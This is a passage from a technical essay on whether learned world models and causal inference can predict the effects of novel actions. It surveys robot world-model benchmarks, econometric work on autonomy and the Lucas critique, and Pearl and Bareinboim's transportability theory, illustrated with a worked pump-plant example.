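Yu and colleagues treat level 4 as the threshold for claims about interventions, because a model can do well on levels 0 to 3 while largely ignoring the action. They name seven works that explicitly test level 4. Most of the works in their survey did not report level 6 results, and almost none reported an exploitability gap. Higher scores on the lower levels are a poor substitute for these results. Yu and colleagues cite WorldArena, a benchmark that combines sixteen measures of video quality with tests of usefulness. The two kinds of test ranked models differently.

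In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) ran a level 4 test by carrying out the same short action sequences, from the same starting states, in a simulator and in the model. The test first checked that the model's internal state contained the relevant quantity, such as the speed of a simulated running robot. This check separates a model that no longer represents the speed from one that represents it but mispredicts how an action will change it.

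Three versions of the model LeWorldModel passed this check on the running robot, but their predictions of how the actions would change its speed were worse than predicting no effect. Comparing the model's internal features as a whole would have missed the problem, because the predicted and real changes in those features pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89). The part of the predicted change that determined speed, however, was nearly unrelated to the real effect and about twice as large as it should have been. Five versions of another model, PreJEPA, did less badly but predicted effects close to zero. These results show that such failures occur, but they come from only two simulated tasks and a horizon of five steps, so they can't establish how common the failures are.

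Vakalis also compared five sizes of a third model, TD-MPC2. Although the largest was among the most accurate at predicting rewards, it predicted how actions changed the robot's movement least accurately, and its performance collapsed when it was used for planning.

Inferring actions from video of people adds a problem that resetting the scene and trying different actions does not solve, as Yu and colleagues point out. The component that infers the actions is also learned and can be wrong, so this test measures the whole pipeline and not the world model alone. Errors in the inferred actions can also be mistaken for exploration, because they add variation to the action labels that had no effect on the world. This makes coverage look better than it is.

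### Agreement with real and simulated trials

Many developers now use world models to estimate how often a robot policy will succeed. They run several policies in both the model and a reference environment, then compare the success rates. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) measures agreement mainly by the correlation between the two sets of rates.

These correlations can be very high. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with evaluations on real robots. *PrimeSim* (November 2026) reports 0.99 for eight policies, with an average gap of 2.8 percentage points, but its reference was a conventional simulator. The eight policies' success rates ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%, which makes them easier to rank than policies of similar quality.

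The direction of the errors matters too. A comparison model in the *PrimeSim* test underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, which might lead a developer to reject a good policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) found overestimation, the more dangerous error, in its baseline model, which showed robots completing tasks after grasps that had failed. Further training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 points, again measured against a simulator.

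A world model that agrees with real results on one set of policies may not agree on another. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits an error in the model. Optimising a policy may well lead it to do both.

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for small changes to a simulated scene, such as moving an object, that sharply reduced a policy's success rate, then checked whether seven world models predicted the drop. In 95.2% of cases on one set of two-armed tasks, the models underestimated the drop. A developer relying on them could conclude that a policy was robust even though moving a basket slightly would make it fail.

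The models were also poor at predicting why policies failed. Their estimates of how often a policy would choose the wrong goal, or fail to carry out the right one, were off by an average of 15.9 to 33.5 points, depending on the model. Even the model that best tracked overall success was weak at predicting the stage at which different policies failed. The benchmark includes tasks on a real humanoid robot, but tests the effect of changing the scene only in simulation.

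### Finding the actions a model predicts badly

A common safeguard is to train several models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Vakalis found that this can fail where it is most needed. Among five PreJEPA models, the rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 for actions like those of a policy trained on the task, but only 0.027 for random actions, which made disagreement almost useless as a warning for them. Disagreement remained informative in tests of two other kinds of model, which suggests that engineers need to check it separately for each model and range of actions.

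*World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for a world model's errors by working backwards from possible outcomes. A generator trained on video without action labels proposes several plausible future states. An inverse model then infers which action would lead to each one, and the world model predicts the result of that action. A large mismatch between the proposed state and the predicted one suggests that the world model is wrong. The robot carries out the action with the largest mismatch, and the result is added to the training data.

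The method relies on the assumption that inferring an action is easier than predicting its full result. In a cluttered room, predicting the next scene requires accounting for every object, while inferring the action may require tracking only the gripper and the object it touched. Liu and colleagues prove, for a linear model, that this advantage grows as scenes become more complex, unrelated noise increases and labelled data becomes scarcer. Across nine simulated tasks, their method needed about half as much data as existing methods to train a world model, and it improved the resulting policies by over 22%.

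The method is therefore useful for improving thin coverage, but less useful for approving an unprecedented action. The generator produces only futures like those in its videos, and the inverse model is trained on the same few labelled actions as the world model. If an action appears in neither the videos nor the labelled actions, the three components may agree and still be wrong. The method also improves the model by carrying out the action with the most doubtful prediction, which is harmless in a simulator but could cause a bearing to seize in a real plant.

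## What an action changes and what it leaves unchanged

Suppose the plant now records wear, its operators have tried both throttle settings on every kind of pump, and there is plenty of data. A model can then learn that throttling cuts a worn pump's risk of failure from 80% to 40%. Predicting what will happen when a controller takes over the throttle still requires assuming that the takeover replaces the operators' rule and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. More data of this kind cannot establish that assumption, which philosophers and computer scientists call modularity and economists call autonomy.

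It can fail in ordinary ways. Suppose the plant's fitters take a throttled pump as a sign of a worn bearing and grease it. The 40% failure rate for worn pumps when throttled then depends partly on the grease. If a controller throttles all 1,000 pumps, throttling no longer indicates wear, and the fitters will stop greasing pumps because of it. If an ungreased worn pump fails 60% of the time when throttled, 160 pumps will fail, while the model predicts 120. The model is wrong even though the records were accurate, because changing the rule for throttling also changed how the fitters decide which pumps to grease.

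### Autonomy

The idea is older than causal graphs. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, explained it with a car. By testing the car on a flat, dry road, a driver can find an accurate relation between the pressure on the pedal and the top speed. The driver can use this relation to drive at a chosen speed, but it may fail if any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold, because they describe how some parts of the car behave whatever happens in the others. Borrowing a term from the economist Ragnar Frisch, Haavelmo calls a relation more "autonomous" the larger the class of changes under which it would still hold.

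Haavelmo also shows how a relation with little autonomy can look like a law. In one of his examples, prices rise when firms invest more than households save, and banks raise their interest rate in the same circumstances to protect their reserves:

    price growth            = k × (investment − saving)
    change in interest rate = c × (investment − saving)

Both k and c are positive. Combining the equations gives price growth = (k/c) × change in interest rate, so in the records prices rise whenever banks are raising the rate. But in the same model, a high interest rate discourages investment and encourages saving, which brings prices down. A bank that relied on the pattern and raised its rate to push prices up would push them down instead. The pattern existed only because of the banks' usual policy, which the bank would be changing.

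The failure rates in the pump records have the same weakness, because they combine the effect of throttling with the operators' reasons for throttling. Haavelmo stresses that no formal test of an equation can show how autonomous it is. A pattern may have lasted for years only because nothing happened to break it. Finding the relations that would survive a change requires factual knowledge about the system.

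Whether a mechanism is autonomous also depends on the change in question. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, credits Leonid Hurwicz with the clearest statement of this. Hurwicz defined a structural relationship in 1962 as one that stays the same under a given class of policies. A world model is therefore structural only relative to a specified class of actions. The equation for pump failure, for example, might still hold after any change of throttle setting but not after the flow is reversed. An engineer predicting the effect of a novel action therefore has to list the mechanisms it replaces and give reasons for thinking it leaves the rest unchanged.

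An action may change the pattern that a predictive model has learned. A participant in a discussion recorded in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* pointed out that an old regime and a new one may share the value of a parameter, while the expected value of y for a given x can change with the regime.

### Can mechanisms always change one at a time?

Pearl's definition of an intervention assumes that one equation can change while the others stay the same, a property called modularity. In *Modularity*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that causal systems can lack this property, contrary to Pearl, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward, and others.

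In a pump, for example, speed causes both the flow and the load on the bearing, and the shape of the casing affects both relationships. A designer who reshapes the casing to change the equation for flow will therefore also change the equation for load.

The dispute has mostly concerned a related principle, the causal Markov condition, which holds that once we know a variable's direct causes, the variables it does not affect carry no further information about it. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), Hausman and Woodward argued that the condition is implicit in the view that causes can be used to manipulate their effects, so nobody can give up one and keep the other. Cartwright's criticisms led them to acknowledge gaps in the argument and rebuild it in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004),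 they added that violations would conflict with the widely shared expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously.

In *From metaphysics to method*, Cartwright (2006) replied that their proof is invalid. She also argued that its premise requires only that a relation be causal if it passes a certain kind of test, not that causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

A safety check at the plant requires evidence about the plant's own valve, but it doesn't need to settle this dispute. Even if Hausman and Woodward are right that causation and manipulation go together, the particular means available to an agent may change more than one mechanism. Modularity may also hold for turning a particular valve even if Cartwright is right that it generally fails.

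### When people respond to the policy

An action is especially likely to change mechanisms made up of people's decisions, because people act on what they expect others to do. In the 1970s, economists commonly fitted a model to past data and then simulated alternative policies with the same parameters. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas objected that the equations in these models describe people's decision rules, and that the best decision rule depends on the policy people expect. Changing the policy therefore changes the equations. He argued that forecasting well in the short term is no evidence that a model can compare policies.

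One of Lucas's cases is a tax credit for firms that buy machines. Let a machine cost 1, let the cost of capital be 14% a year, and let machines wear out at 15% a year. Leaving out the tax on profits, the cost of using a machine for a year is what the firm pays now, with interest, minus what the machine will then be worth:

    yearly cost = 1.14 × (1 − credit now) − 0.85 × (1 − credit expected next year)

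Next year's credit matters because it would make new machines cheaper, and so reduce the value of used ones. For a credit of 10%, the formula gives:

| What firms expect | Cost when there is no credit | Cost when there is a credit | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit is likely, but once granted it is permanent | 0.290 | 0.261 | 0.029 |
| A credit lasts one year, after five years without one on average | 0.307 | 0.176 | 0.131 |
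| Years with and without a credit alternate | 0.375 | 0.176 | 0.199 |

Estimates at the time treated the investment tax credit as permanent. In Lucas's model, investment responds in proportion to the fall in cost, so a one-year credit could have about 4.5 times the estimated effect, and an alternating credit about 7 times. He notes that the 4.5 figure would probably be somewhat smaller if firms took longer than a year to adjust.

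The firms, the machines and the 10% are the same in every row. Only the rule behind the credit differs, so "set the credit to 10%" does not fully describe the action. The same problem arises for an agent that works among people. An action may change their habits once it becomes routine, even if a single trial would not. The fitters would probably keep greasing throttled pumps if the controller throttled one extra pump for one afternoon.

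Lucas thought economists could still forecast the effects of policy when a government follows a stable rule that firms understand, because they can study how behaviour depends on the rule. He thought no model could predict the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions.

*Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) treats the problem as a missing variable. If a model leaves out expectations, its parameters will seem to change whenever expectations do, and including expectations should keep them stable. In the plant, this would mean modelling what the fitters believe about throttled pumps instead of assuming that they always grease them. Heckman also calls the evidence mixed on whether policy changes have shifted the parameters of economic models. Lucas's argument establishes that a model can fail in this way, but finding out how often this happens takes data.

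### Forecasting what nobody has tried

Heckman (2010) divides policy questions into three classes: what a policy did where a government carried it out, what the same policy would do elsewhere, and what a policy "never historically experienced" would do. Questions about novel actions belong to the third class. Heckman thinks the branch of economics modelled on randomised trials does not address this class, since a trial measures the effect of the policy that was tried. Heckman and Pinto (2022), in *Causality and Econometrics*, add the further task of understanding the mechanisms that produce a policy's effects.

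The economist Jacob Marschak worked out in 1953 how such a forecast could be possible. His example, as Heckman describes it, is a tax on a good that has never been taxed. Suppose buyers demand 100 − 2p units at a price p, and sellers supply 3p units when they receive p. Without a tax, the price settles at 20 and buyers take 60 units. With a 25% tax, buyers pay 1.25p when sellers receive p, so the market balances where 100 − 2.5p = 3p. Sellers then receive about 18.2, buyers pay about 22.7, and sales fall to about 54.5 units.

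The records contain price changes but no taxes. The forecast works if buyers respond to a price rise caused by a tax as they would to any other price rise. Heckman emphasises that an analyst has to know the demand and supply equations and also has to connect the new policy to something that varied in the past. If a government introduced a tax that varied at random, and buyers had never faced uncertainty like it, the analyst could not make that connection and so could not forecast the tax's effects.

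Heckman discusses a study of college choice by Cameron and Taber. If students enrol when the expected gain from college exceeds its cost, only the difference between the two affects their choice. Raising the expected gain by $1,000 should then have the same effect on enrolment as cutting tuition by $1,000, so observed differences in tuition could be used to predict that effect even if the expected gain has never varied.

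Engineers can reason similarly about the pumps. If throttling prevented failures only by cooling the bearing, a new water jacket that cooled the bearing equally should prevent as many. But throttling may also reduce the load on the bearing, in which case the jacket would prevent fewer failures than predicted.

These connections depend on the form of an equation. For example, price and tax enter the demand equation only through the amount that buyers pay. A causal graph would show that both affect demand, but not how they combine. Heckman and Pinto criticise the do-calculus, Pearl's rules for deriving the effects of interventions from a graph, partly because, they argue, it cannot use the restrictions on the form of equations that econometricians routinely rely on.

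Marschak also noticed that a forecaster often needs only some combination of a model's parameters, which may be much easier to identify than each parameter separately. Heckman calls this Marschak's maxim. To find out how much a price rise would hurt consumers, for example, an economist needs the demand curve but not the supply curve.

The throttled bearing from the previous section shows both the use of the maxim and its limit, which is that a combination of parameters helps only with actions that leave it unchanged. The bearing's temperature follows z′ = 0.9z − 0.4a + noise, and the controller always sets a = z, so we can learn only the combined equation z′ = 0.5z + noise from the records. That is enough to predict how quickly an unusually hot bearing will cool if the controller keeps its rule. If the controller starts to throttle half as much, the equation becomes z′ = 0.7z + noise, and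 calculating the 0.7 requires knowing the 0.9 and the 0.4 separately.

### One description, several actions

An operator could throttle the pump by closing a valve or by slowing the motor, and the two might affect the bearing differently. The notation do(a) is then ambiguous, because it specifies the value of a variable but not how the operator sets it.

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines analyse an invented example in which high LDL cholesterol tends to cause heart disease and high HDL cholesterol tends to prevent it. Researchers unaware of this difference record only total cholesterol, which is medium when exactly one of the two is high.

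| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Setting total cholesterol to medium can therefore lower the risk from 48.4% to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on how a doctor does it. The 48.4% is the overall risk in the example, where 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently.

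Among people with medium cholesterol, those with high LDL outnumber those with high HDL by 32 to 12, so a world model trained on these people's records would predict a risk of 60.9%, which matches neither figure. This prediction is correct for the mixture in the population, but no single treatment that fixes both levels would produce that risk.

A randomised trial would not reveal the problem either. A trial of a drug that raised HDL and lowered LDL would give a risk of 10%, and Spirtes and Scheines note that nothing in the results would show that this figure depended on the drug used. They would accept several answers to the original question, including the full range of possible effects or simply "can't tell", but they call it misleading to give just one possible effect without a warning.

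A coarse description of an action can be enough to predict one outcome but not others. In a variant of the example, the risk of heart disease is 30% at medium cholesterol whichever kind is high, so setting cholesterol to medium has a definite effect on heart disease. But HDL also causes a different disease, with a probability of 90% when HDL is high and 20% when it is low. A safety check limited to heart disease would approve both ways of reaching medium cholesterol and miss a large difference in side effects.

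Epidemiologists have argued about the same problem in real data. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman, quoted in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (2016), object to estimates of how many deaths obesity causes, because observational studies do not show how each person reached a given body mass index, and exercise and liposuction might affect mortality differently. They conclude that a causal claim needs a specific intervention. The paper objects that this requirement would rule out studying states such as obesity or high blood pressure as causes, and would limit epidemiology to the study of interventions.

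Pearl gives a different answer in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, where he argues that do(obesity = x) does not depend on the method used, because it refers to a hypothetical minimal intervention that sets obesity to x and does nothing else. This makes the expression meaningful, but an agent cannot carry out such an intervention. It has to use an actual method, and a safety check needs to predict that method's side effects too.

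Researchers disagree about how much detail is enough. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors' Reply to: VanderWeele et al.*, complain that users of this approach have never made clear what an intervention is, or what makes one well defined. VanderWeele (2018) attributes the ambiguity to not specifying enough of the state of the world, at least where it affects the outcome. For the pump, the description would have to cover the valve, the motor and how fast the operator makes the change, if each of these affects the bearing, but it could leave out the colour of the control panel. Deciding what to leave out requires causal knowledge, so a description can seem complete only because nobody suspects that a missing detail matters.

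### Actions that the model has no variable for

Describing an action in more detail helps only if the model has variables for those details. Some actions create a new connection, and no setting of the model's existing variables can represent these actions.

Suppose two pumps serve separate lines. Each fails 10% of the time, independently, so both fail together 1% of the time. An agent then opens a new pipe between the lines, and whenever either pump fails, the surge wrecks the other. Both pumps now fail together 19% of the time, and neither fails alone.

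The old model cannot reproduce this pattern at any fixed pair of throttle settings, because it always treats the two failures as independent. Settings that raised each pump's risk to about 44% would give the correct 19% chance of both failing. But the model would then predict a 49% chance that exactly one pump fails, which never happens in reality. The general reason is that do(a) can remove arrows from a causal graph but never adds arrows or variables.

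If a planner's actions consist of throttle settings, it will represent opening the pipe as leaving both throttles where they are. The model will then return the usual failure rates, so the planner may not detect that anything is missing.

An engineer who has thought of the pipe can easily add a variable for whether it is open, which makes opening it an ordinary intervention. But the pipe was closed in every record, so the records do not determine what opening it would do.

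Economists face this difficulty when they forecast demand for a product that nobody has sold before. Heckman describes a solution by Kelvin Lancaster, who treated a new good as a new combination of characteristics that existing goods have. An engineer could similarly describe a new lubricant by its viscosity and heat resistance, and predict its effect from the effects those properties had in earlier lubricants.

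This works only if earlier lubricants differed enough in these properties and the list includes every property that matters. Domencich and McFadden, who used a similar scheme to forecast consumers' choices, assumed that the unrecorded attributes of a new good resemble those of the old ones. A lubricant that dissolved the pump's seals, which no earlier lubricant had done, would violate that assumption. The plant could not learn of this danger from its own records, but it might from those of another plant that had already used the lubricant.

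## Carrying causal knowledge into a different setting

A plant with no evidence about an action may be able to use evidence from a plant that has tried it. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) present a theory of when this is legitimate, which they call the theory of transportability. They complain that researchers usually list "threats" to generalising a result and rarely state the assumptions that would permit it. They suggest this is partly because giving a warning makes researchers look prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism.

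The theory distinguishes a source, where someone has done experiments, from a target, where engineers want a prediction but have only records. P is the source's distribution and P* is the target's. Suppose the original plant now records wear, and its owner knows how often worn pumps and sound pumps fail under each throttle setting. The owner also runs a sister plant with the same model of pump, where half the bearings are worn, compared with 20% at the original. The owner wants to know how many of the sister plant's pumps would fail if a controller throttled them all.

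### Selection diagrams

A selection diagram is a causal graph that both settings share, with extra nodes, called selection nodes, to show where they may differ. An arrow from a selection node to a variable means that the variable's mechanism, or the distribution of the unrecorded factors that affect it, may differ between the settings. For the sister plant, one selection node points to wear and none points to failure. This means assuming that pumps with the same wear and throttle setting are equally likely to fail at either plant.

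Leaving out a selection node means assuming that a variable's mechanism is the same in both plants. If every variable had one, the diagram would show the plants sharing no mechanisms, and the original plant's experiments would be useless. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that knowing where two settings differ is harder than drawing a causal graph for one. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, add that a variable can have the same distribution in two settings even though its mechanism differs. They also note that when a hidden factor differs between settings, every variable it directly affects needs a selection node.

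An effect is transportable if it is identifiable from the diagram, the source's records and experiments, and the target's records.

### The rules of do-calculus

The do-calculus, which Pearl published in 1995, is a set of three rules for replacing one causal expression with another that has the same value. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, states them as conditions on a graph. In plain words:

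- We can add or drop an observation if it carries no further information about the outcome.
- We can exchange setting a variable for observing it if the variable's own effect is its only remaining connection with the outcome.
- We can add or drop an action if it does not affect the outcome.

Each condition has to hold given the other actions and observations in the expression, and we can check it by tracing paths in the graph. For example, once the plant records wear, the exchange rule gives P(y | do(a), w) = P(y | a, w).

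The rules are complete for this purpose. If no sequence of them turns an effect into an expression without the do-operator, the graph and the records do not determine the effect, and determining it would require a further assumption, such as linearity.

Transport has a different goal because the source can supply terms that contain a do-operator. The goal is to find an expression in which every term can be estimated either from an experiment that would give the same result in both settings or from the target's observational data.

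### The transport formula

Let z stand for recorded variables that the action does not affect, such as wear. The basic formula takes three steps:

    P*(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(a), z) P*(z | do(a))    average over z
                  = Σ_z P*(y | do(a), z) P*(z)            the action does not change z
                  = Σ_z P(y | do(a), z) P*(z)             the settings share this effect

The last step is valid if z is S-admissible. This means that once someone sets the action from outside, the action and z together block every path from a selection node to the outcome. At the sister plant, the only such path runs through wear, so recording wear is enough. The plant can combine the original plant's failure rates with its own share of worn pumps:

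    Throttled:   0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5%  = 22.5%
    Full speed:  0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%

Copying the original plant's overall rates of 12% and 24% would have given about half the true risk. The sister plant's operators may also have different habits, but that would not matter, because a selection node that points only to the throttle setting has no influence once a controller sets the throttle.

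Demographers have reweighted results in this way for over a century. The formula fails if z is the wrong variable. Suppose neither plant records wear, but both have vibration sensors. At the original plant, 90% of worn pumps and 10% of sound ones give a high reading. At the sister plant, half of all pumps do. If the sensors behave alike at both plants, half the sister plant's pumps are worn, and 22.5% would fail when throttled. But its sensors may be more sensitive and give high readings for 40% of sound pumps, in which case only 20% of the pumps are worn and 12% would fail.

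Reweighting the original results by sensor reading predicts 17.6%, which is wrong in both cases because high readings don't indicate wear equally often at the two plants. At the original plant, 69% of the pumps with high readings are worn, compared with 90% or 36% at the sister plant, depending on the case. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point about a medical trial that records patients' language skills but not their age.

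A variable that the action changes needs another formula. If the sister plant has better ventilation, throttling may cool its bearings more. With t for bearing temperature, the prediction becomes:

    P*(y | do(a)) = Σ_w P*(w) Σ_t P*(t | a, w) P(y | do(a), w, t)

The failure rates come from the original plant, while the wear and the temperatures at each setting come from the sister plant. The formula requires that, among pumps with the same wear, no hidden factor affects both temperature and the throttle setting, or both temperature and failure. The sister plant must also have already used the setting on both worn and sound pumps, so the formula can't predict the effect of a setting that is new there.

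Engineers may not know which variables to record. In *Variable selection for transportability*, Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues (2019) simulated a treatment whose average effect was 70 in the source and 40 in the target. Every S-admissible set of variables gave unbiased estimates. Including all the causes of the outcome made the estimates more precise, while adding variables that differed between the populations but did not affect the outcome made them less precise. They also show that transporting the difference between two treatments can require fewer variables than transporting the risk under each treatment. A safety check usually needs the risk itself, and therefore the larger set of variables. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) uses a Bayesian method to find suitable variables.

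### When the failure mechanism differs

Suppose now that the original plant pumps water and the sister plant pumps a slurry, whose solids settle and block a pump when the flow is slow. The diagram then needs a selection node that points directly to failure. Recording wear does not block this path, so the original plant's failure rates cannot stand in for the sister plant's. The true rates might be:

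| Pumps | Water, throttled | Water, full speed | Slurry, throttled | Slurry, full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn | 40% | 80% | 70% | 85% |
| Sound | 5% | 10% | 50% | 15% |
| Half worn, half sound | 22.5% | 45% | 60% | 50% |

If the engineers overlooked the difference, the formula would still give 22.5% and 45%, and a controller would throttle every pump even though full speed would be safer. The calculation would not reveal the mistake, because its inputs are the same for both fluids.

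If the sister plant's records include wear, and its operators have used both settings on both kinds of pump, the engineers can estimate the effect from those records alone. If the records leave out wear, even unlimited experiments at the original plant are not enough.

Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove this with two models that agree on all the available data but disagree about the effect of an action at the target. In the pump example, suppose operators throttle a pump when a hidden coin lands heads and run it at full speed when it lands tails, so their settings always match the coin. In both models, a pump at the source fails if its setting does not match the coin. At the target, pumps fail when the setting matches in the first model, and always fail in the second. Both models therefore predict that every pump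 in the target's records failed. But if a controller throttled every pump at the target, half would fail in the first model and all would fail in the second.

### Deciding whether a formula exists

In a large graph, an engineer who can't derive a formula with the rules of do-calculus may just have missed the right sequence of steps. Bareinboim and Pearl's algorithm, sID, determines whether a formula exists. It groups variables connected by hidden common causes and splits the effect into factors, one for each group. Each factor describes how the variables in a group behave when someone holds all variables outside the group fixed. For each factor, the algorithm checks whether the target's records determine it or whether an experiment at the source can supply it. If it can obtain every factor, it multiplies them and sums over the variables that are not part of the question. If not, it returns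 the part of the graph that blocks the calculation, called an s-hedge.

Bareinboim and Pearl prove that the algorithm is sound, meaning that any formula it returns is correct, and complete, meaning that it returns a formula whenever one exists. They prove completeness by showing that whenever there is an s-hedge, two models can fit the diagram and all the data but give different values for the effect. Their earlier procedure could miss transportable effects.

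After such a failure, the engineers know they need different data or a stronger assumption. The failure may come from a difference between the settings that is far from the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl give a diagram in which the outcome's mechanism is the same in both settings, but a difference further upstream still prevents transport.

sID is complete only relative to the diagram it is given. If the engineers left out the selection node for the slurry, sID would return the formula that gives 22.5%. The algorithm also assumes that every distribution is known exactly and that experiments can be run on any variable in the source.

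### Several sources, substitute experiments and policies

Later work relaxed some of these limits. In ordinary meta-analysis, researchers take a weighted average of several studies, which Pearl describes as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". He proposes splitting the target effect into parts and taking each from a study that can supply it. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) restates a general version of the problem, known as mz-transportability, in which each of several sources allows experiments on only some variables.

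Several sources together can determine an effect that none of them determines alone. In Park and Lee's example, an agent will set a variable A, and the question is how this affects an outcome Y through two others, B and C. One source has only ordinary records, and its mechanism for A differs from the target's. In the other, the mechanism for C differs, but experimenters have set A and C themselves. The records show how C responds to A and B. The experiments show how B and Y behave for each setting of A and C, and the difference in C's mechanism does not matter because the experimenters replaced it. With superscripts for the sources, the effect is:

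    P*(y | do(a)) = Σ_b,c P¹(c | a, b) P²(b, y | do(a, c))

The target's operators may have no way to set C, but they can still use the results of experiments that did.

Sometimes engineers cannot test an action itself but can vary something related, such as changing the flow of coolant when closing a main valve might be too dangerous. Bareinboim and Pearl call this a surrogate experiment, and report that there is a complete method for deciding when such experiments determine the effect of the original action.

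A controller may also follow a policy, such as throttling only the worn pumps. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) shows that predicting the effect of a policy requires the effect of each action at each value of the variables the policy responds to. If π(a | z) is the probability that the policy chooses a when it observes z, then:

    P*(y | do(π)) = Σ_z P*(z) Σ_a π(a | z) P*(y | do(a), z)

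With water in its pumps, the sister plant would lose 25% of the pumps if it throttled only the worn ones. Throttling every pump would lower the loss to 22.5%, but the sound pumps would no longer run at full output. If it throttled 90% of worn pumps and 10% of sound ones, as the original operators do, it would lose about 26.8%.

In *General Transportability of Soft Interventions*, Correa and Bareinboim (2020) extend the theory to interventions that change how a variable responds to others without fixing its value. They give a necessary and sufficient graphical condition for transport, and an algorithm that decides whether the available data determine the effect. *Intervention Generalization* (2023) cautions that these methods are less clearly defined when one intervention affects several variables at once, which an agent's new action may well do.

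### Partial transportability

When the data do not determine an effect exactly, they may still narrow it to a range. Suppose the original plant has never throttled a worn pump. The risk from throttling the worn half of the sister plant's pumps could then be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall risk from throttling every pump there is between 2.5% and 52.5%. The risk at full speed is 45%, which falls within that range, so the data do not show which setting is safer.

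Park and Lee's algorithm calculates such ranges for more complicated graphs. It splits an effect into factors, as sID does, and uses a lower or upper bound for any factor that no source determines exactly. It discards any formula that relies on a probability that could not have been observed in the source, and if no formulas are left, the range remains 0 to 1. A planner can then drop any action whose best possible result is worse than another action's worst possible result.

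These ranges are valid but may be wider than necessary. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, show how to find the tightest upper bound when every variable has finitely many values. Their method works because a pump can respond to two throttle settings in only four ways: it can fail under both, under neither, only when throttled or only at full speed. Hidden causes, however complicated, affect the answer only through how common each of these four types of pump is and which settings the operators choose for it. A computer can therefore search the mixtures of types that reproduce the source data and keep the shared mechanisms the same, and find the worst result at the target.

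For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues use neural networks that share parameters wherever two settings share a mechanism. They tested image and data classifiers rather than actions, but their results show that good performance in the source settings may guarantee little about performance in the target. In one simulation, a classifier had error rates of 1% and 4% in its two source settings but 90% in the worst target setting that fitted the assumptions.

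In another test, classifiers had to recognise handwritten digits whose colour matched the correct label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other. The selection diagram allowed the relationship between colour and label to change in the target. An ordinary classifier could be wrong about 95% of the time there, and two methods designed to cope with such changes could be wrong 90% and 65% of the time. Training against the worst case reduced this error rate to about 25%, the best possible under the assumptions, but only that method had the selection diagram.

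In *Computational Identifiability*, Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026) replace the mathematical derivation with a search. They draw many causal models from a chosen distribution, simulate data from each, and train a neural network to predict the true effect from the data. The effect counts as identifiable if the network's error stays within a chosen tolerance with high enough probability. Unlike the theory of transportability, this method accounts for limited data.

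In Bynum and colleagues' transport experiment, a hidden factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The experiments set treatment levels at random between −1 and 1, but the networks had to predict what would happen if everyone's usual level rose by one. Mixing experimental data with ordinary records sharply improved the predictions, especially when the hidden factor was strong. But a network given only experimental data did worse than one given none. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch between the treatment levels in the experiments and those in the question.

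The answer also depends on which causal models the researchers simulate. If none of them includes slurry that settles at low flow, a small prediction error in the simulations is no evidence that the network would predict the effect of settling.

### What can be transported for a novel action

All the transport formulas need results from an action that someone has already taken somewhere. Mehrotra and colleagues state this as a condition they call transport-positivity. For example, if the target has worn pumps, the same action must have been taken on worn pumps at the source. If no plant has ever run a pump in reverse, no plant can supply P(y | do(reverse), w), so the formula can't be applied.

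An untried action is an exception when it works through steps that people have studied separately. Suppose no pump in service has ever had a water jacket. Engineers have fitted a jacket to a pump on a test bench and measured the bearing's temperature, but they never ran the pump long enough to see whether it would fail. In separate experiments, staff at the original plant heated and cooled the bearings of pumps running at full speed and recorded which pumps failed.

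| Pumps | Fail if hot | Fail if cool | Run hot without a jacket | Run hot with a jacket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn | 90% | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| Sound | 30% | 5% | 20% | 0% |

With j for fitting the jacket, the formula for the sister plant is:

    P*(y | do(j)) = Σ_w P*(w) Σ_t P_bench(t | do(j), w) P_plant(y | do(t), w)

A worn pump with a jacket would fail 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% of the time, and a sound one 5% of the time. Half the sister plant's pumps are worn, so 27.5% of its pumps should fail at full speed with jackets, compared with 45% without them. Nobody has yet observed how jackets affect failure.

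The prediction depends on several assumptions about the graph. The jacket must affect failure only through the bearing's temperature, and among pumps with the same wear, no hidden factor may affect both temperature and failure. The jacket must also cool bearings in the plant as it did on the bench, and a bearing at a given temperature must be as likely to fail at the sister plant as at the original one.

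The assumption that the jacket can affect failure by only one route is the hardest to support. If a jacket leaked water into the bearing's oil, the graph would need a direct arrow from the jacket to failure. Neither set of experiments would show that effect, because the bench test was too short for a slow leak to matter and the heating experiments did not involve a jacket. The prediction could therefore be much too low even if every experiment were accurate.

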